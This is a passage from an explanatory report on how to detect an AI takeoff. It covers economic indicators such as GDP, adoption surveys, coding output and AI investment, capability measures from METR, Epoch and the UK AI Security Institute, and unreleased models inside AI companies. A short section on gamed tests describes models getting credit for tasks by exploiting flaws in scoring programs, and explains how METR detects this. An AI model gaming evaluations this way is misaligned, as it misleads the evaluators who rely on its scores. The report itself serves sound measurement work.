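The 30-day publication delay is therefore a small problem once growth is very fast. The effective delay is longest at the start of a takeoff, when growth is only slightly above normal and people must wait for more quarters and better data. In the two-part economy described earlier, where AI output grows tenfold a year, quarterly growth first reaches an annual rate of 9% around year 1.55. An agency as quick as BEA would publish that figure about a month later. The first one-year doubling begins at about year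 2.1, so even prompt and accurate statistics would give a clear signal only about half a year before the doubling begins.

### Seeing faster growth and passing the test

Output data would show an acceleration long before output completed a four-year doubling. Suppose output had been growing 3% a year, and growth jumped to 19% at the start of January 2027 and stayed there. BEA would publish the first American figure covering the faster growth at the end of April 2027. But output would not complete a four-year doubling until the end of 2030, because any four-year period that started earlier would include some slow growth.

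World output is usually reported in calendar-year totals, which would delay the result further. The total for 2030 would be only about 87% higher than the total for 2026, because slower growth during 2026 and the gradual rise in output during 2027 both lower the ratio. The first pair of years to show a doubling would be 2027 and 2031. The IMF would normally publish its first estimate for 2031 in January 2032, nearly five years after the faster growth had become obvious in quarterly data.

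A fast takeoff has the same problem over a shorter period. Nobody could confirm a one-year doubling until the year was over, when the economy would already be twice its former size. Anyone using output as a signal should therefore track the growth rate rather than wait for a doubling.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker is a working version of such a signal. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes twelve indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. Three come from six that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. The lab dropped the other three because they were hard to measure or could be read as evidence for or against explosive growth, and added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation.

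For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high or low values to persist. It then simulates many paths the indicator might have taken after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and compares a one-year moving average of the real data with the same average of the simulated paths. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against takeoff, and anything else is neutral.

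The lab updates the results monthly. On 10 June 2026 they stood as follows:

| Verdict | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence (3) | Computing and related equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (7) | Growth in output, in output per hour of labour, in total factor productivity and in energy consumption; the ten-year real interest rate; two measures of how much spending on a product ultimately goes to owners of capital |

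Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. No indicator gave evidence against takeoff, but the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Trammell, who works on the project and also criticises output as a measure, likewise finds little sign of rapid automation in economy-wide data.

Five of the twelve verdicts were positive, but about 2.4 would be expected by chance even if nothing had changed, since about one indicator in five would still reach the 80th percentile. The choice of baseline also raises the count. The lab compares current values with the 2010 level, so an indicator that was already rising before 2020 can score highly just by continuing to rise. The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, and in its notes it describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical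 upward trends. Those two indicators may reflect decades of change in the American economy more than recent AI. The mild verdicts are consistent with a boom in building data centres. The indicators for output growth and productivity, which would show AI raising production, were all neutral.

The moving average makes the tracker less sensitive to a single odd quarter, but slower to reflect changes in growth. When growth rises steadily, a four-quarter average reaches any given level about four and a half months later than the latest quarter's rate does. After a sudden change, the average takes a full year to reflect the new rate completely.

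This again matters more for small changes than for large ones. If growth jumped from 2.5% to 19%, the average would reach 6.6% after one quarter, high enough to stand out at once. A lasting rise from 2.5% to 3.5% would lift the average by only a quarter of a point each quarter. If growth varied as little as it has over the past six quarters, the mild threshold would be about 0.6 points above the old rate and the strong one about 1.2 points. The smaller rise would typically cross the mild threshold in its third quarter and never cross the strong one. The tracker's actual thresholds for output growth are probably wider, since its baseline includes the recession of 2008–09.

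## How AI capability reaches output, and how long it takes

Even prompt and accurate statistics can't show a capability that nobody uses. A firm that wants to use a new AI model has to pay for access, let its staff try it and then change how they work. That usually means connecting the model to the firm's data and software, training people and deciding who checks the results. Output rises only when the firm makes and sells more, or when workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

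*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, separates two costs that determine whether a firm adopts AI. The first is the price of running the model, which people can observe fairly well. The second is the one-off cost of fitting it into the firm's systems, which hardly anyone can measure. Cheaper chips reduce only the running cost, so a model may do a task for pennies and still not be worth installing.

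### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm can make its productivity look worse before it looks better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, needs heavy investment in redesigned processes and new skills. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this work but miss much of the asset it creates. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms invest, then rises faster than actual productivity once the uncounted asset starts to raise sales.

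Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing $100,000 of goods a year, and reassigns ten of them for two years to rebuild its processes around AI.

| Year | Workers making goods | Goods made by each of them | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting the new processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
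| 2 | 90 | $105,000 | $94,500 | $105,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The last column includes work on the new processes, valued at what those ten people could have made instead. Measured productivity falls 10% in the first year and rises 27% in the third, when the true rise is 14%. The firm has the AI throughout, but its measured productivity does not pass the starting level until the third year.

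The J-curve can explain away any disappointing figure. Productivity would be flat if firms were investing heavily in new processes, but also if AI were not much use to them. American data also show no obvious dip. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts growth in output per hour at 1.9% a year over 2020–25, up from 1.0% over 2010–19. But the improvement began well before most firms had used AI, so Morningstar points to other causes, such as labour shortages that pushed firms to buy labour-saving equipment.

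### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, since large firms use AI more. By the second quarter of 2026, the unweighted share was just over 21%, according to a TechInformed report on a BEA paper.

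That is a rise of about three percentage points in half a year. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in about 2031. Adoption of a successful technology often speeds up in the middle, so the real date could well be earlier.

Firms also report whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and their answers have become more accurate. In late 2023, their answers implied that the share of firms using AI would grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. Two years later, just over 20% expected to be using AI in six months, and almost exactly that share were. If the answers stay this accurate, they will give about six months' notice of a surge in adoption.

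In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that runs through that month therefore reflects the new wording as well as any change in behaviour.

The answer also depends on whom a survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Neither figure measures how much work AI does. A clerk who drafts one email a week with a chatbot counts the same as a programmer who has handed most of the job to AI. Soto and colleagues report that use is still shallow even where many firms have adopted AI.

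### More code, but few more releases

AI should affect output first in software, because programmers adopted it early and the tools are unusually good. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects, and covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

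| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of its level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%, and even those releases may not have found users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps there has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to discover them.

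Developers were not randomly assigned the tools, and they tend to adopt one when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. They also applied this method to two ordinary programming tools and found very small effects, which supports their method. The estimate for releases is less reliable than the one for commits because it excludes everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. This cut the sample of people who adopted the agent Claude Code from about 17,000 to 2,800. By contrast, an earlier randomised trial, which they cite, found that AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19%.

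Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code arriving at each stage and the human effort applied there, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing reviewers. If the amount of code is multiplied by *A*, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

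[*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3),

where *θ* is the percentage rise in that stage's output from the first 1% of extra code. Take *θ* = 0.5. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The formula holds human effort fixed, so it somewhat understates what happens when developers who write less code spend more time reviewing.

In the model, the ceiling on the gain disappears once AI can do every stage, including review and release. Weak growth in releases before then is therefore poor evidence about growth afterward, and the amount of finished software could increase slowly for years and then very quickly.

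### The dispute over AI investment in 2025

So far AI's clearest effect on American GDP has come from building data centres, and estimates of that effect range from most of the growth in 2025 to almost none. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, measures the contribution of AI-related investment, including research and data centres. Gizmodo reports the result as 39% of growth in the third quarter, though the paper's own summary refers to the first nine months. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, told the Atlantic Council in January 2026 that AI investment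 had contributed "basically zero".

Most of the gap comes from imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys $100 million of servers and $80 million of that pays for foreign parts and assembly, investment rises by $100 million, statisticians subtract $80 million of imports, and GDP rises by $20 million. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that the subtraction is large because factories in Asia make and assemble most of the hardware. World output includes the whole $100 million, since the imported $80 million counts as production in other countries.

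Morningstar thinks the near-zero figure leaves out too much, though it doesn't object to subtracting imports. It adds data centres' buildings and non-computing equipment, along with spending on AI services that the accounts treat as investment. It puts the contribution at 0.4 percentage points of growth in 2025, or 0.6 after correcting for official figures that understate investment in computing equipment. Goldman also estimated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official statistics (Fortune, 2025).

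| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patro and Rubinton | AI-related investment before subtracting imports | 39% of growth in part of 2025 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment after subtracting imports | about zero in 2025 |
| Morningstar | A wider range of AI investment, including data-centre buildings and AI services | 0.4 points in 2025 |
| Soto and colleagues | Software, data centres, power facilities and computers, less net computer imports | 0.14 points in late 2025, 0.73 in early 2026 |

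The Federal Reserve estimates also vary widely from quarter to quarter. In the last three months of 2025, the spending added about 0.75 points to annualised growth, but imports offset 0.61 points of that, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of the growth officials were reporting at the time. The categories include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI, because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

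These figures all mainly measure spending on AI, which counts towards output whether or not the systems do useful work. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the services sold from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. Growth from those services would be better evidence that AI was doing work people valued.

### Why AI production barely appears in GDP

The volume of AI services has already grown rapidly by one measure. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, estimates spending on AI computing by converting the electricity that American data centres use into hours of chip time and multiplying by rental prices. On this basis, spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year.

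They then adjust for quality. The price of AI output at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell about 94% a year, so each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. Multiplying 2.4 by 16 gives nearly 39-fold annual growth in the output of AI models.

Korinek and McKelvey give several reasons why almost none of this is visible in GDP:

- Most AI output is an input to something else. When a law firm pays for an AI service, GDP counts the legal advice that the firm sells and does not count the AI a second time.
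- Prices fall nearly as fast as volume rises, so revenue grows far more slowly than output.
- Statisticians record the activity under many headings, among them cloud computing, software publishing and professional services.
- Many people use AI free of charge, and measures based on revenue record nothing for that use.

Some of these reasons explain why GDP could miss the AI itself, but not why it would miss the results of using AI. If AI let law firms give far more advice, GDP would rise under legal services, however the AI itself was counted. The lack of a visible surge in GDP is therefore still evidence that AI has not yet transformed production. Korinek and McKelvey largely accept this and don't claim that mismeasurement much affects today's headline figures. They calculate that growth would have been four percentage points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into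 final products, but they offer that as an upper bound. Users do not become 16 times more productive when the price of a model with the same score falls to a sixteenth.

They warn that if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, buyers would compare its price with wages instead of with last year's AI, and the price might stop falling. Growth in AI output that had barely shown up in GDP could then start to appear there, "potentially abruptly".

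### Indicators of a shift from building to using

Soto and colleagues propose public indicators that would show AI's effects spreading beyond investment, and arrange them in the order in which earlier technologies affected the economy.

| Group | Examples | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | Length of task an AI system can complete, cost of AI chips, export prices of Korean memory chips | Capabilities advancing rapidly |
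| Investment and adoption | Technology companies' capital spending, data-centre construction, chip production, share of firms using AI | Investment booming, adoption rising |
| Productivity and labour | Productivity by industry, youth unemployment, layoffs and job openings | No broad change |

They describe the economy as in a "buildout phase". Productivity is growing faster in industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in others, but this was already the case, and the gap has not clearly widened. Signs of a real shift would include a widening gap, a lasting change in employment among the workers most exposed to AI, or productivity gains that followed the capital spending.

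These readings also give a rough minimum for the delay. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and more than three and a half years later economy-wide productivity showed no large effect. The systems of 2022 could do much less than today's, so part of that time was spent waiting for better AI, and the delay for current systems may be shorter. The indicators rely on public data, so they would not help with a system that a company used only internally.

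### AI companies' revenue as a faster signal

AI companies' sales are an intermediate step between adoption and output, and are often reported within weeks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because, like output, it is hard to game. By his count, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

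A change in the mix of companies could produce that apparent acceleration on its own. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one firm starts with sales of 90 that triple every year and another starts with sales of 10 that grow tenfold, their combined sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither firm has sped up. Todd makes the same point about Anthropic, which may slow down once it has no more customers to win from OpenAI. His total also leaves out Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

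AI revenue is also uncertain. Morningstar puts American AI services revenue in 2025 at perhaps $100 billion, while Korinek and McKelvey's model implies $164 billion. Chip shortages and falling prices can also hold revenue down even when demand is strong and use is growing fast. Todd therefore also tracks the rental price of AI chips, which had long fallen by about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. This rise could be an early sign of the change that Korinek and McKelvey describe, or just a temporary shortage.

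For defenders, the most serious fault of revenue as a measure is that it begins only when a model is released. When Todd wrote, Anthropic had not yet fully released Mythos, which he says has dramatic hacking abilities, so the sales figures he was studying came almost entirely from weaker models.

### Slow diffusion as a limit on AI's effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these delays will persist. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that people, organisations and institutions change slowly, and that caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. So they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

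The adoption and coding figures fit this view fairly well. Only about a fifth of American firms report using AI, and a huge increase in code has led to a modest increase in finished software. Revenue growth fits it less well, as does the prospect that AI will take over the reviewing and reorganising that now slow firms down.

Critics reply that some dangerous uses, such as attacks on a hospital's computers, don't require broad adoption. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research before any customers have access to it. To address misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences at the point of attack, such as better filters against fraudulent email, and point out that defenders can use AI too.

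The reply is strong for harms that a few people could cause, though attackers may also face delays. It is much weaker for harms that depend on widespread use of AI, such as mass unemployment or institutions gradually handing their decisions to machines. Slow diffusion gives people time to anticipate these harms, and output and adoption figures are reasonable ways to watch for them.

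## Reading public measures of AI capability

For harms that don't depend on wide adoption, defenders need measures of capability itself. These measures depend on which tasks are tested and on the choice of scale, which can make the same progress look fast or slow.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as fast as they can, and averages the successful times. It then runs an AI model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance *p* of completing a task that takes a person time *t*:

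*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

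The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. An AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at the horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
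|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |

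The first five rows come from METR (2026), and the last from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the earlier rows may be slightly high. METR put the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

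### Why the doubling times disagree

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from three to seven months. Most of the difference comes from the starting date, and some of the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

| Models since | Doubling time, older 170 tasks | Doubling time, newer 228 tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
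| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures in the first row match partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose 55% and the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 35%, although neither model had changed. Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end make the trend steeper.

Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This could have made the 89-day doubling time misleadingly short, since GPT-4o had a horizon of only about five minutes in May 2024. But the horizon also doubled about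 every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both past the easier range, so the effect probably explains little of the recent speed.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. The trend could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, but this possibility is untested.

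### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) don't last long enough to show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on a new benchmark, and that their scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links 41 benchmarks through models that took more than one of them, much as a school could compare two exams using pupils who sat both.

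Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The model's capability on that scale is its ECI.

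Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A later Epoch estimate, for the period starting in September 2024, is 14 points a year.

A point on this scale has no natural economic meaning. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". A rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, a visual-puzzle benchmark of equal difficulty, the same rise lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. Neither gain corresponds to a particular rise in sales or jobs. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150, progress of about 15 points a year would be about 0.75 points a year.

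### One set of models, three speeds

Progress can appear to be speeding up on one scale but not on another. The table compares two successive periods of about half a year each, using METR's horizons and Epoch AI's scores for the same three models.

| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (164 days) | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (182 days) | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | +8.2 points | +5.6 points | Slowing |
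| Doublings of the 50% horizon | 1.8 | 1.8 | Steady |
| 50% horizon in hours | +2.6 hours | +8.4 hours | Accelerating |

The ECI slowdown could be noise, because the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 overlap. The steady row is also uncertain. If METR's March correction lowered GPT-5's figure by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the row would show 1.5 doublings and then 2.1, which looks like acceleration.

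Over longer periods the two measures agree better. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the ECI rose 15 points a year, the 80% horizon would double every four months, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

Neither scale is more valid than the other. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we would need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement to say whether AI is accelerating, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability. Test scores can still be used to rank models and to show that a model has passed a particular threshold, which is often all a defender needs to know.

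### A measure tied to one threat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies the time-horizon method only to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and it reports the 80% horizon. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. For comparison, AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2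 months since late 2024.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes results comparable, but they understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks in which the attacker already has access. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It completed another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The networks had no active defences, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-guarded bank. The results are still more relevant to hardening than a general index is, because they concern a threat that defenders can prepare for.

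### Saturated, faulty and gamed tests

When a test is saturated, scores bunch near 100% and the uncertainty about a model's ability extends upward. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the results set a lower bound on its ability but hardly any upper bound. Because a saturated test has no harder tasks, progress can seem to stop while models are still improving. The ECI postpones the problem by adding harder benchmarks, but it can't rank models that get top scores on all of them.

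Faulty test items are hard to spot from the score alone. A broken scoring program can keep every model below 100% or reject a strong model's correct answer. One sign of a fault is that scores change when the testers fix the test. In its 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on.

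A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Cheating can be detected only from the record of what the model did, because the score looks the same as for a real success. METR searches these records using AI and keywords, then several people review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Benchmark results published without such checks deserve less trust.

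### Tidy tests and messy work

Even a sound, difficult test may represent real work badly. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. According to Second Thoughts, METR once scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16, and they averaged 3.2. None scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The problem becomes visible when models that score well on the test do much worse on real assignments.

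OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46% of its research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A projection from ECI scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

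Performance on messy work is nonetheless improving. OpenAI's success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. But it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR began to address the problem in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of tests, and its full title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

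The gap between AI performance on tests and in real work is probably smaller for hacking than for research management. An intruder can usually tell immediately whether a break-in worked, and developers can train models most easily on tasks with that kind of feedback. Weak results on open-ended research therefore give defenders little reassurance about cyberattacks.

### Reporting delays and misleading dates

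A capability score can appear on the day of release, since outsiders sometimes test a model beforehand. METR's own evaluations take at least one to two weeks. Comparing its update log with Epoch's release dates gives these delays:

| Model | Days from release to METR's published horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 |
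| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 |

A capability score is typically published after a delay of about 30 days, similar to that for the first estimate of a quarter's US GDP, but it doesn't also depend on AI first spreading through the economy. However, scores are available only for models that outsiders are allowed to test, and not for all of those. After METR's May 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 still had no published time horizon.

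Dating a model by its release can also distort the trend. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and gave customers access on 16 April 2025. The ECI rose 2.9 points from o3 to GPT-5, which is 4.6 points a year counted from the announcement and 9.4 counted from the release, so the choice of date roughly doubles the apparent speed. Even the announcement may come well after a model first had its abilities. A model can also improve without a new name, as Mythos Preview did when AISI received a later version that scored higher.

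The public trend excludes models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the acceleration is clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the chart.

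## Estimating progress inside AI companies before release

It helps to separate two quantities when estimating a company's unreleased progress. The *delay* is the time between the company's first use of a model and its release. The *capability gap* is how much better the best internal model is than the best public one on a given day. The gap depends on both the delay and how fast the company's models are improving, so it can't be worked out from the delay alone.

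If progress is steady, the capability gap between a company's internal and released models is the release delay multiplied by the rate of progress. Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI includes private tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Before October 2025, it was roughly 15 points a year.

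| Delay | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 7 months | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| 10 months | 12.5 | 24.2 |

If a company always waits three months before releasing a model, it will have twice as much unreleased progress when its rate of progress doubles. An outsider who watched only the release schedule would not notice the change.

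### How long companies have waited

OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in August 2022 and released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. Staff did not have the finished product for all of that time, because OpenAI was still training it and testing its safety. For o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, the delay was about ten months, counting from press reports in November 2023 of an early version of the method.

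In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. Outsiders could not test the model, but they knew roughly what was coming, so the public can have some warning of a capability even when its release is long delayed.

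In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argue that the public can't see the most advanced AI systems, and that these hidden systems deserve much more attention. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, believes competition now keeps delays before release short, because a company that holds back a better model risks losing customers to rivals.

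Anthropic's models in 2026 give each side some support. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, the evaluation group that measured the time horizons, had data on three unreleased models. Training finished in July for Model 2, in August–September for Model 3 and in September–October for Model 4. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 was still unreleased at least three months after its training had finished.

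The gap was smaller than those three months suggest. On METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, and dprkay guesses that each pair are versions of one underlying model. The internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, customers had a slightly weaker version of Model 2 while Model 2 itself was unreleased.

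Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of the same model, on 9 November. If that model was Model 4, it reached customers within about ten weeks of finishing training; otherwise, Model 4 had still not been released. Only vetted organisations can use the Mythos variant, for cybersecurity and biomedical research, so the release date differs between users.

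Redwood's view fits this evidence somewhat better, at least for one company over a few months. But Acharya and Delaney's concern can still apply when delays are shorter than in 2022, because at Anthropic's recent pace, about as much progress goes unseen outside the company during a delay of three and a half months as did during seven months before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

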